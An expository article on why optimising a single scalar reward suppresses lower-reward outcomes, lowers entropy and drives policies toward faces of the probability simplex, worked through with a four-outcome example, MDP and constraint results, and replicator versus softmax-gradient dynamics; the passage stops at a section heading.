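# Mode suppression, entropy loss and face collapse when a single scalar reward is optimised

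## The three effects and the setting in which they are claimed

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in what a generative model produces. A language model with mode collapse gives nearly the same story in reply to a thousand requests, and an image model gives every picture the same recognisable look. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of generators that often learned to produce only a few of the kinds of image in their training data. Researchers now use it, alongside "diversity collapse" and "entropy collapse", for the loss of variety in many models after training on a reward. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online overview, lists some of the odder symptoms, such as chatbots that steer unrhymed verse towards rhyme or cannot produce random numbers.

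The general claim behind these reports covers any system, in any domain, that samples outcomes, scores each one with a single number, and shifts probability towards the high scores. According to the claim, repeating this for long enough has three effects: the lower-scoring outcomes vanish, the entropy of the distribution falls, and the distribution ends on a lower-dimensional face of the probability simplex. Part of this is a theorem, and part holds only under assumptions that this short statement leaves out. The three effects can also occur separately, so stating the claim exactly requires some terminology.

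### The setting

An *outcome* is anything the system can produce, such as an answer, an image, a molecule or a robot's movement. Training changes the *policy*, which is the probability distribution over outcomes. For a language model, the outcomes are whole responses. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length make the number of possible responses finite, so the policy is still an ordinary, though very long, list of probabilities.

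A *scalar reward* is a single number for each outcome. In maths training it is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In drug design it may combine how well a molecule binds with how easily a chemist could make it, but a combination folded into one number is still a scalar. The usual objective is the average reward under the policy. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ, that average is

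J(p) = Σ pᵢ rᵢ.

Training forms a *closed loop* when a policy is repeatedly updated on the scores of its own samples. Drawing a hundred samples from a frozen model and keeping the best one is not a closed loop, because the next hundred will come from the same distribution. In a closed loop, an outcome that becomes rarer in one round supplies fewer samples for the next. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the setting to what they call an outcome-selection bandit. Each step only draws one outcome from the policy and returns its reward, so any collapse cannot come from the complications of a long sequence of actions.

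### An example with four outcomes

Here is such a bandit, small enough to check by hand.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A and B tie for the highest reward, C is nearly as good, and D is worthless. At the start, C is the most likely outcome and the average reward is 0.76.

The *simplex* is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. With two outcomes it is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle. With four, the possible policies fill a tetrahedron, which is three-dimensional because three of the probabilities determine the fourth. Each corner, or *vertex*, is a deterministic policy, which always produces the same outcome. The starting policy is a point inside the tetrahedron, closer to corner C than to any other corner.

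A *face* is the part of the simplex on which only outcomes from a chosen subset may have positive probability. The faces of the tetrahedron are its four vertices, six edges, four triangles and the whole solid; a *proper* face is any of these except the whole solid. The average reward equals 1 at every point of the edge AB and is below 1 everywhere else, so AB is the best face. The maximisers of any linear function on a polytope form a face, a standard fact that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses in one of its proofs.

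The *support* of a policy is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. *Entropy*, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out the policy is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 at a vertex and reaches its maximum, log 4 or about 1.39, at the centre of the tetrahedron. The starting policy has an entropy of about 1.28 nats, which is close to the maximum.

### Three effects that come apart

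A *mode* is an outcome, or a group of similar outcomes, that holds a distinct concentration of probability. In *mode suppression*, modes whose reward is below the maximum (C and D in the example) lose probability. In *face collapse*, the policy converges to a proper face. Unlike "mode collapse", it is not an established term.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) | Smallest face containing it |
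|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 1.28 | whole tetrahedron |
| D removed | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 | triangle ABC |
| C and D removed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | edge AB |
| Even split of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | edge AB |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | vertex A |
| Mostly A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.17 | whole tetrahedron |

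Suppressing C and D completely restricts the policy to the edge AB but does not determine whether B survives. B has the maximum reward, so losing it is not mode suppression in the sense just given and must have a cause other than a low score.

The policy in the last row has an entropy of 0.17 nats, far below that of either mixture on the edge, yet it still gives all four outcomes positive probability. Even a steep fall in entropy therefore does not by itself put a policy on any proper face.

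A face can be a single point or nearly the whole simplex, so knowing that a policy ended on a face is not very informative without knowing which one. With a thousand outcomes, a policy that has lost exactly one of them is on a proper face, but its maximum possible entropy has dropped only from 6.908 to 6.907 nats.

For a policy that converges, completely losing some outcome is the same event as face collapse, because a point lies on a proper face exactly when at least one of its coordinates is zero. Complete mode suppression therefore implies face collapse. The converse fails. A policy that ends at vertex C has collapsed to a face, and the outcomes it lost include the two best. Face collapse also limits entropy to at most log m on a face with m outcomes, but that limit can exceed the policy's initial entropy. For example, a policy that starts with 0.95 on D, 0.02 each on A and B, and 0.01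 on C has an entropy of about 0.25 nats. If it ends evenly split between A and B, it has lost every low-reward outcome and collapsed to an edge, but its entropy has risen to 0.69 nats. Entropy loss guarantees face collapse only if entropy falls all the way to zero. One outcome must then hold all the probability, so a policy that converges has reached a vertex.

### Zero, and too small to see

Most trained policies never reach a face. A softmax policy computes its probabilities by exponentiating a list of raw scores, called logits, and normalising the results. An exponential is never zero, so every probability is positive. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that standard language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, also have *full support*, meaning that they give some positive probability to every possible output, including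 invalid ones. For such policies, face collapse describes only the limit of training, because the policy is still inside the solid at every finite step.

In practice, the *effective support* shrinks. This is the set of outcomes likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples. An outcome with probability p appears at least once among K independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is roughly Kp when p is small. B appears in about 57% of batches of eight at its starting probability of 0.1, but would appear in fewer than 1% at 0.001. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, treat 1/K as the threshold far below which an outcome receives effectively no learning signal. They call the loss irreversible for a policy that learns only from its own samples.

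The difference between a tiny probability and zero matters both in practice and mathematically, though. Five thousand samples will almost certainly include an outcome of probability 0.001, but no number of samples will produce an outcome of probability zero. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, is infinite from any full-support policy to a distribution with exact zeros. Dymetman uses this to show that one natural-looking training target cannot be used with the KL divergence in that direction.

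### What counts as one outcome

All of the numbers above depend on what counts as one outcome, a choice made before any training. A thousand equally likely wordings of one proof have an entropy of 6.9 nats if we count strings, but zero if we count methods. Two different, equally likely proofs with one wording each have 0.69 nats by either count. Counting strings makes the first collection look about ten times as diverse, although a mathematician would rather have the second. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar object more generally that entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on what the solutions contain.

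The geometry also depends on how outputs are grouped into outcomes. Suppose A and B in the example are two phrasings of the same answer. Merging them gives one outcome with reward 1 and starting probability 0.4, which turns the tetrahedron into a triangle and shrinks the best face from an edge to a vertex. The same trained policy can then count as fully deterministic when A and B are merged but not when they are separate.

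Grouping paths by their end point can also create an imbalance from the start. Sinha and colleagues set up a grid in which 35 paths lead to one end point and 7 lead to another with the same reward. If every path were equally likely, the first end point would begin with five times the probability of the second.

Common measures of diversity can mistake rewording for a change of approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether pairs of correct maths solutions used the same underlying approach, then compared the answers with two common distance measures, one based on overlapping words and one on embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). On these measures, light rewording could place two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. Rewarding textual difference during training also failed to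 preserve variety of approach. Among 16 correct solutions from a small open model, Lee and colleagues counted about 2.30 distinct approaches on average before reward training and 1.79 after training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, which scores each sample against others drawn for the same prompt). With an added reward for textual difference, the average was 1.52, lower than with plain GRPO. A variant that rewarded the use of different equations averaged 1.88, slightly better than plain GRPO but still below the starting model. A language model made these counts, and it agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, so small gaps should be treated with some caution.

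The problem is milder in fiction. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), stories from trained models converge in meaning by one measure but still make logically distinct claims by another. There is probably no single correct way to group outputs, but if a report of collapse doesn't name the grouping it uses, readers can't tell what has collapsed.

### Four places where loss can arise

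Suppose training on the example leaves only A. B, C and D may have disappeared for different reasons.

**The objective.** Any probability left on C or D lowers the average reward, so no optimal policy includes them. Every split of the probability between A and B gives an average reward of 1, so the objective alone permits the loss of B but does not require it. Lochab and colleagues prove this for rewards of 0 and 1, where a policy that always gives one correct answer and a policy spread evenly over all correct answers are equally optimal. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same result for image generation and robot control.

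Two update rules can climb the same objective from the same starting point and end at different places on the edge AB, with one keeping A three times as likely as B and the other eliminating B. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, attributes the collapse to the choice of rule. In its example, a widely used algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) keeps shifting weight onto one of two foods although their rewards differ little, while an alternative rule settles at 27% pizza and 73% cookies. But a 27/73 split does not maximise average reward if the rewards differ at all, so the alternative rule also changes the goal, and the example is not a clean comparison of two ways to reach the same one.

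Sampling can reduce diversity even without a reward, because each update is computed from a finite batch rather than the policy's full distribution. If the policy produces A and B equally often, a batch of eight contains four of each only 27% of the time, and the update follows the batch. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) analyses models trained repeatedly on their own output and finds that their range of configurations also shrinks. In one case, a model of many two-valued units, the average value wanders at random until all the units have the same value, and then stays there.

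A real model's parameters do not let it set the probability of each outcome separately. Suppose each outcome is a string of two symbols, with A = 00, B = 11, C = 01 and D = 10, and the model chooses the two symbols independently. (It could not match the starting probabilities exactly, but that does not affect the point.) If it sometimes produces 00 and sometimes 11, it must also sometimes produce 01 and 10. It can therefore reach corner A or corner B but no point on the edge between them, so it must give up one of the two outcomes to get an average reward of 1. Dymetman works through a larger case, in which a three-token string is valid when its first and last tokens match, but the model's last token depends only on the middle one. He distinguishes this limitation from an optimiser's failure to find the best policy the model could represent.

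Several recent papers attribute collapse mainly to the objective. Sinha and colleagues call it "a structural consequence" of maximising average reward, whatever the optimisation algorithm, though their theorem assumes a particular update rule, gradient ascent on a softmax policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective induces collapse "by construction" under specified conditions, such as a weak penalty for departing from the original model combined with equal rewards for correct answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) likewise treats entropy collapse as independent of any particular algorithm. The strongest wording is in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026), which shows that some deterministic policy is optimal and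 concludes that unregularised training "inevitably leads to deterministic policies". The tie between A and B shows that this conclusion does not follow from linearity alone.

Lochab and colleagues more carefully attribute the loss to both the objective's indifference and the training dynamics. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar limit their claims further. Their theorem on the decay of diversity covers GRPO, STaR (which retrains a model on its own successful solutions) and DPO (which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers), and they note beneath it that it is "not a general statement about every scalar-only objective".

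## Why the best policy for an average reward lies on a face

The part of the claim that concerns the objective has a proof of a few lines. Let r* be the highest reward of any outcome. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the average reward equals

J(p) = r* − Σ pᵢ (r* − rᵢ).

Each term in the sum is an outcome's probability times its shortfall from the best reward, and no term is negative. The average therefore reaches r* exactly when every outcome with a shortfall has probability zero. In the four-outcome example, C has a shortfall of 0.1 and D has a shortfall of 1. The starting policy's average shortfall is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24, so its average reward is 0.76.

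The optimal policies are thus the distributions that put all their probability on top-scoring outcomes. If only one outcome has the top score, the only optimum is a vertex. If k outcomes share it, the optima fill a face of dimension k − 1, such as the edge AB in the example. If all outcomes have the same reward, every policy is optimal and the face is the whole simplex.

The proof works because J is linear. Moving one percentage point of probability from D to A raises the average by 0.01 whether A is rare or already common. The gain never diminishes, so keeping some probability on D is never optimal. Moving probability between A and B doesn't change the average, so the update rule and the starting point determine where on the edge a training run ends.

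A nearly optimal policy can still put some probability on outcomes outside the best face. Outcomes whose rewards fall short of r* by at least Δ can together have at most a fraction (r* − J)/Δ of the probability. At an average reward of 0.99, D can therefore have at most 1%, but C can have as much as 10%, even though the exact optimum gives both zero probability.

### From a face to a single answer

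A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some vertex, so at least one deterministic policy is always optimal. Stochastic policies can be optimal too, although at least two recent papers infer from the vertex result that the optimum is deterministic.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies why language models become overconfident under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward here is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Its first proposition is that, without entropy regularisation, any optimal solution "assigns probability mass 1 to a single trajectory", meaning one complete response. An even split between two correct responses, like the one between A and B, is a counterexample.

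Their detailed proof comes close to the correct result. It shows that incorrect responses must have probability zero, then states that every distribution over the correct responses is optimal and that these distributions form a face. In the last step, "any optimal solution" becomes any optimal solution "attained at an extreme point". An extreme point of the simplex is a single response by definition, so this step describes only the corners of the face. Ma and colleagues add that the result holds for any number of correct responses, but as a statement about all optima, it holds only when there is exactly one.

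During GRPO training with no KL penalty, the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The linear argument can explain whatever part of the rise came from removing wrong responses, but not any concentration among correct ones, since they all earn the same reward.

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* takes the same step with a different kind of reward, but the gap matters less there. The reward for a token is the logarithm of its probability under a fine-tuned model. For one token in a fixed context, the paper infers from linearity that the best policy always picks that model's most likely token. This is correct if a single token is strictly the most likely. The paper does not state this condition, but a neural network's output will usually meet it. The result describes the optimum of an unregularised objective, whereas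 the paper's training objective includes a KL penalty.

The argument also does not extend token by token to whole responses. Suppose the most likely first word has probability 0.6 but none of its continuations exceeds 0.3, while another first word has probability 0.4 and one continuation with probability 0.9. Choosing the most likely word at each step gives a pair with probability at most 0.18, while the other pair has probability 0.36. This method therefore fails to find the best response, which is still unique unless there are ties.

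### When the top rewards tie

How often ties occur depends mostly on how the reward is made. A learned reward model outputs a real number for each outcome, so the rewards of n outcomes form a point in n-dimensional space. Two given rewards are equal only when this point lies on a particular hyperplane, which has zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of outcomes, so the hyperplanes together also have zero volume. If the point is drawn from any distribution with a density, ties have probability zero and the optimum is almost surely a vertex. Mathematicians call such a property *generic*.

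A right-or-wrong reward takes only two values, so it is not generic in this sense. Every correct response ties with every other, including rewordings, different methods and copies with an extra blank line. If a maths question has a million correct responses, the best face has dimension 999,999. If a faulty checker rejects everything, all responses score 0 and the best face is the whole simplex.

Learned rewards can tie too. A reward model that scores only the final answer gives the same score to all solutions with the same answer. Limited numerical precision also creates ties. bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, has only 128 values from 1 up to 2, so if a thousand outcomes have scores in that range, many must tie.

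Even when the optimum is unique, it may be only slightly better than other policies. If B's reward in the example were 1.001 instead of 1, always producing B would be the only optimal policy, but an even split of A and B would lower the average reward by only 0.0005. If A had the extra 0.001 instead, the optimum would move to the opposite end of the edge. A reward model's errors can easily be larger than that. With continuous rewards, the objective therefore selects a single outcome, but when several outcomes have nearly equal rewards, the selection can depend on noise.

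### Several decisions in a row

So far we have treated each sample as one choice. For a robot or a game player, the standard model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the system is in some state, the policy chooses an action with probabilities that depend on the state, and the action determines a reward and the probabilities of the next state.

In an MDP the average reward is generally not linear in the action probabilities. If a robot earns 1 only by turning right at two successive junctions, and it does so with probabilities x and y, its average reward is xy. Linearity returns with a change of variables. Let d(s, a) be the fraction of the time that the system is in state s and takes action a, usually with later steps discounted. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, write the average reward in these *state-action frequencies* as

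J = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a).

Not every list of frequencies is possible, because the robot cannot turn right at the second junction more often than it arrives there. In the discounted version, each state s must satisfy a balance equation,

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where μ is the distribution of starting states, γ is the discount factor, P gives the transition probabilities, and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side is the total frequency of state s, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. These equations are linear, so together with the requirement that no frequency is negative they define a polytope, and J reaches its maximum at one of the vertices.

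Every vertex comes from a deterministic policy. With S states there are S balance equations, and a vertex of a polytope defined by S equations and non-negativity has at most S positive coordinates. If the system visits every state, each state needs at least one positive coordinate, so each has exactly one, and the policy always takes the same action there. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, prove the version for long-run average reward with a similar count of dimensions. The result is much older, and Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, trace the linear-programming formulation to 1960.

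This again shows only that a deterministic optimum exists. If two deterministic policies are both optimal, every point on the segment between their frequencies is also optimal. Müller and Montúfar show that if two policies differ in only one state, blending them moves the frequencies along the straight line between the two, though at an uneven speed. So with all other decisions held fixed, mixing two actions in one state never earns a higher average reward than the better of the two.

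A deterministic policy in an MDP can produce more than one outcome. On a slippery floor, a robot that always tries to turn right still ends up in different places, so its paths have some entropy even though its choices are deterministic. In text generation, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so a deterministic policy gives exactly one response to each prompt.

### Constraints that preserve a mixture

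A limit on the average of some other quantity can make a mixture of outcomes strictly better than any single outcome. Suppose the outcomes in the running example take different amounts of computing time, and the average time may not exceed 2 seconds.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Seconds | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward − 0.05 × seconds | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 |

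Always producing A breaks the limit, while always producing C stays within it and earns 0.9. An even split of A and C takes exactly 2 seconds on average and earns 0.95, more than any other permitted policy. The optimum is still on a proper face, the edge AC, but it gives C half the probability despite its lower reward and gives B none, even though B has the highest reward.

In the last row of the table, with a penalty of 0.05 per second, A and C tie for the best net reward, so an optimal policy can use only these two, and the time limit fixes the split between them. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) proves the corresponding result for controllers with a limit on the probability of failure. When a penalty replaces the limit, a uniquely best deterministic policy is the only optimum for the penalised objective. If several tie, any mixture of them is optimal,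 and all other deterministic policies have probability zero in every optimal mixture.

In general, with m extra linear constraints, an optimal mixture can have up to m + 1 outcomes. The m constraints and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 give at most m + 1 binding equations, so a vertex of the restricted polytope has at most m + 1 positive probabilities. In MDPs, the mixture is over deterministic policies instead of outcomes. For sensors with a cap on how often they transmit, *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) finds that a deterministic policy is optimal if the best unconstrained policy already respects the cap, and that otherwise the optimum mixes two deterministic policies. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) extends the count of N + 1 policies for N constraints to continuous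 time and much more general state spaces.

Redundant constraints don't increase the number of deterministic policies needed. According to *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), r + 1 deterministic policies are enough if the binding constraints have rank r, meaning only r of them are independent. On any face of more than r dimensions, the policy could move in some direction without affecting any of those constraints, so a suitably chosen optimum lies on a face of dimension r or less.

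These bounds leave room for very little diversity. With a thousand outcomes and three constraints, some optimal policy uses at most four outcomes. Its entropy is at most 1.39 nats, compared with 6.91 for an even spread over all thousand. (Ties can make more diverse policies optimal as well, but the constraints don't require them.)

### States that look alike

The guarantee that an MDP has a deterministic optimal policy assumes that the policy can see the full state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a small example where the policy cannot. The agent has two actions and cannot tell the two states apart, but a different action is correct in each. The correct action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is.

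A *memoryless* policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. If it always takes the same action, it earns R at most once and then −R at every later step. If it chooses by coin toss at every step, its average reward is zero. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is −8 for the best deterministic memoryless policy and 0 on average for the coin toss, and the gap grows without limit as R increases.

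Montúfar and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which n states look identical but each has its own correct action. A correct action pays 1 and moves the agent to a random state, while a wrong one pays −1 and leaves it in place. The best memoryless policy chooses uniformly among all n actions. For n = 10 this policy averages −0.8 per step, whereas an agent that always takes the same action eventually gets stuck and earns −1 per step. The optimum is at the centre of the simplex of actions, where entropy is highest, even though the objective is an ordinary average of fixed rewards.

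The objective is still linear in the state-action frequencies here, but the set of possible frequencies has changed shape. A memoryless policy must use the same action probabilities in states that look alike. For states 1 and 2 and actions a and b, this means

d(1, a) d(2, b) = d(1, b) d(2, a).

The equation contains products, so it defines a curved surface within the polytope, and a linear function can reach its maximum partway along a curve. Montúfar and colleagues also bound the randomness needed. If u observations are ambiguous about the state and there are k actions, some optimal memoryless policy is a mixture of at most u(k − 1) + 1 deterministic ones. They prove that no smaller bound holds in general.

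Memory can remove the need for randomness. In the two-state example, simply alternating the two actions loses at most the first step and earns R at every step after that, for a total discounted reward of at least 8. And hidden information alone does not make randomising worthwhile when there is only one decision. Suppose 51% of users prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, the reward is 1 for the preferred answer, and the model cannot tell the users apart. Averaging over users gives A a reward of 0.51 and B a reward of 0.49, so the best policy always gives A. Randomising pays in the examples above because the agent keeps meeting the same observation and its earlier actions affect which state is behind it. (An opponent who adapts can also make randomising worthwhile, but by changing the rewards themselves.)

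### Scalar is not the same as linear

All the objectives so far have been averages of fixed rewards. Zahavy and colleagues study a broader class, *convex MDPs*, where the goal is to minimise a convex function of the state-action frequencies. Average reward is the special case where the function is linear. The class also includes pure exploration, where the agent spreads its visits as evenly as it can by maximising their entropy, and apprenticeship learning, where it tries to match an expert's frequencies.

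Zahavy and colleagues prove that no fixed reward can reproduce some of these goals exactly. Any fixed reward has a deterministic policy among its optima, but for some MDPs no deterministic policy maximises entropy, so the two sets of optima cannot coincide. The researchers instead change the reward from round to round. If the goal is to maximise entropy over two equivalent outcomes, each outcome's reward in a round can be minus the logarithm of its share so far. The best response is then always to choose the less common outcome with certainty. Each round's policy can therefore be a vertex while the running average approaches an even split, which is the middle of the edge.

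Nonlinearity alone is not enough to move the optimum off the face. The logarithm of the average reward is nonlinear in the policy, but it increases whenever the average does, so it has the same maximisers. Some nonlinear terms even favour vertices. Subtracting a small multiple of entropy from the average reward breaks the tie between A and B in favour of the two ends of the edge, so every optimum puts all its probability on one outcome. Ma and colleagues drew that conclusion for the plain average, and it would be true of this objective. An optimum inside the simplex requires a function that curves the other way, so that a mixture can score higher than the average of its parts.

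*A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) combines the average reward with the entropy of the agent's actions and the entropy of the states it visits, and shows that the total is concave in the state-action frequencies when neither entropy has a negative weight. If both weights are positive, the optimal frequencies are unique. In this formulation, an action's immediate reward includes a bonus proportional to minus the logarithm of its probability. The total is still an average of one number per step, but it is no longer linear in the frequencies because that number depends on the policy.

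The term "scalar reward" leaves out the assumptions that put the optimum on a face: each outcome has a fixed score, the objective is the average of those scores, and the policy can be any distribution over the outcomes. In the four-outcome example, the average reward plus 0.1 times the entropy is also a single number to maximise, but its only maximiser gives every outcome some probability: about 42% each to A and B, 16% to C and 0.002% to D.

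## How repeated updates suppress lower-reward outcomes

The average reward determines which policies are best, but not how training reaches them. In the four-outcome example, the update rule determines how quickly C and D lose probability, whether their probabilities ever reach zero, and how the remaining probability splits between A and B.

### One round of reweighting

A simple rule multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ηrᵢ), where η is a step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2020) calls this rule Hedge. It is also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights. With η = 1, one round has the following effect.

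| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Before | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| After | 0.359 | 0.120 | 0.433 | 0.088 |

C has gained probability even though it is not one of the best outcomes, because its reward of 0.9 is above the starting average of 0.76. Its probability has still fallen relative to A's. The rescaling cancels out of any ratio of two probabilities, so one round multiplies the odds of outcome i against outcome j by exp(η(rᵢ − rⱼ)). This factor is 1.105 for A against C, 2.718 for A against D, and exactly 1 for A against B. Because the factor is always finite, a single round never removes an outcome.

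Some other reweighting rules remove outcomes at once. If each probability is multiplied by its reward, D disappears in the first round because its reward is 0. Adding 1 to every reward would keep D, because its probability would then be multiplied by 1 and A's by 2. Hedge gives the same result with or without the added constant.

Over n rounds the factors multiply to exp(nη(rᵢ − rⱼ)), so only the total step size t = nη matters. Fifty rounds with η = 1 and five thousand with η = 0.01 give the same policy. If the step sizes shrink so that their sum stays finite, C keeps a nonzero probability even in the limit of infinitely many rounds. For example, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on sum to 2, so the odds of A against C never grow by more than a factor of 1.22.

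### The replicator equation

With very small steps, Hedge becomes a smooth flow,

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where r̄ is the current average reward. This is the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory, in which pᵢ is the share of a population that plays strategy i. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less.

Dividing both sides by pᵢ gives the rate of change of log pᵢ. Subtracting the same equation for outcome j removes the average:

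d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ.

With fixed rewards, the logarithm of the odds therefore changes at a constant rate. Integrating and normalising gives the whole path:

pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(0) exp(rᵢt) / Σₖ pₖ(0) exp(rₖt).

| Time t | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1.5 | 0.380 | 0.127 | 0.436 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.548 | 0.183 | 0.269 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 0.745 | 0.248 | 0.007 | about 10⁻²² |

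A and B together start with the same probability as C. The odds of getting A or B rather than C then grow as exp(0.1t), reaching about 148 to 1 at t = 50. C gains probability until about t = 1.5, when the average reward passes 0.9, and loses it from then on. If this run were stopped early, C would be more probable than at the start, even though further training would suppress it.

The time needed is inversely proportional to the gap in reward. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes about 4.6 divided by the gap, which is 46 for a gap of 0.1 and 4,600 for a gap of 0.001. Progress also slows near the best face, because the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy, and little variance remains once nearly all samples score about the same.

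### Zero only in the limit

Under the exponential formula, an outcome that starts with a probability above zero never reaches exactly zero. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome's reward can be more than 1 below the average, so pᵢ(t) is at least pᵢ(0) exp(−t). Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove a more general version that allows the scores to depend on the policy and the objective to include an entropy bonus. They also prove that an outcome that starts at zero stays there, because its growth is proportional to its own probability.

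A replicator flow therefore can't return to the inside of the simplex from a face, and it can't reach a smaller face in finite time. The probability of C reaches zero only in the limit, where the policy is the starting policy restricted to the top-scoring outcomes and rescaled to sum to 1. This gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

### Gradient ascent on the logits

Neural networks usually produce logits, and training usually adjusts parameters by gradient ascent. The simplest model of this has one freely adjustable logit zᵢ per outcome and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Raising zᵢ slightly increases pᵢ in proportion to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and decreases every other pₖ in proportion to pₖpᵢ. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

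dzᵢ/dt = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ pₖrₖ = pᵢaᵢ,

where aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄ is the *advantage* of outcome i, its reward minus the average. The difference of two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

This is Theorem 3.1 of Sinha and colleagues. Hennes and colleagues give the same update in discrete steps and compare it with the replicator equation, under which each logit changes at the rate aᵢ. The update differs only by the extra factor pᵢ, which has a considerable effect even at the start of training.

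| Rate of change of the logit at t = 0 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator (aᵢ) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.76 |
| Softmax gradient (pᵢaᵢ) | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.056 | −0.152 |

Under the softmax gradient, A becomes more probable relative to B even though their rewards are equal. B becomes less probable relative to C even though B's reward is higher, because C is four times as common. Neither can happen under the replicator equation.

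The extra factor also makes the last stage of suppression very slow. Suppose only A and C exist and start with equal probability. The replicator equation reduces C to 1% by t = 46 and to 0.1% by t = 69. The softmax gradient takes until about t = 540 to reach 1% and t = 5,060 to reach 0.1%. As C becomes rare, its pᵢaᵢ term shrinks because C is rarely sampled, and A's shrinks because A is barely better than an average made up almost entirely of A. C's probability therefore eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially.

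Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that this pattern is general. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each action, the shortfall from the best average reward after t steps is at most a constant divided by t, and a matching lower bound shows that no faster rate is possible in general. The constant can be very large. For a single choice with one best outcome and a step size of 2/5, their intermediate bound on the shortfall is 5/(tc²), where c is the lowest probability the best outcome has had so far. If c is 0.01, the bound is 50,000/t, which guarantees nothing useful for the first 50,000 steps.

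They also show by example why a factor like c has to appear. Three outcomes have rewards 5, 4 and 4, and the best has a tiny probability, 2ε. The policy's expected reward is nearly 1 below the optimum, but the gradient's norm is at most 3ε, which would normally suggest that training is nearly finished.

An outcome that the softmax gradient has suppressed is also slow to recover if its reward improves. At a probability of 0.001, its logit rises a thousand times more slowly than under the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the problem with repeated matching pennies, in which the learner wins by matching the opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner also has a third action that always loses. The learner sees the reward of every action in every round, so sampling noise doesn't affect the result. Hedge's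 *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best single action in hindsight, stays roughly constant as the game gets longer, while the softmax gradient's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The tie between A and B under three rules

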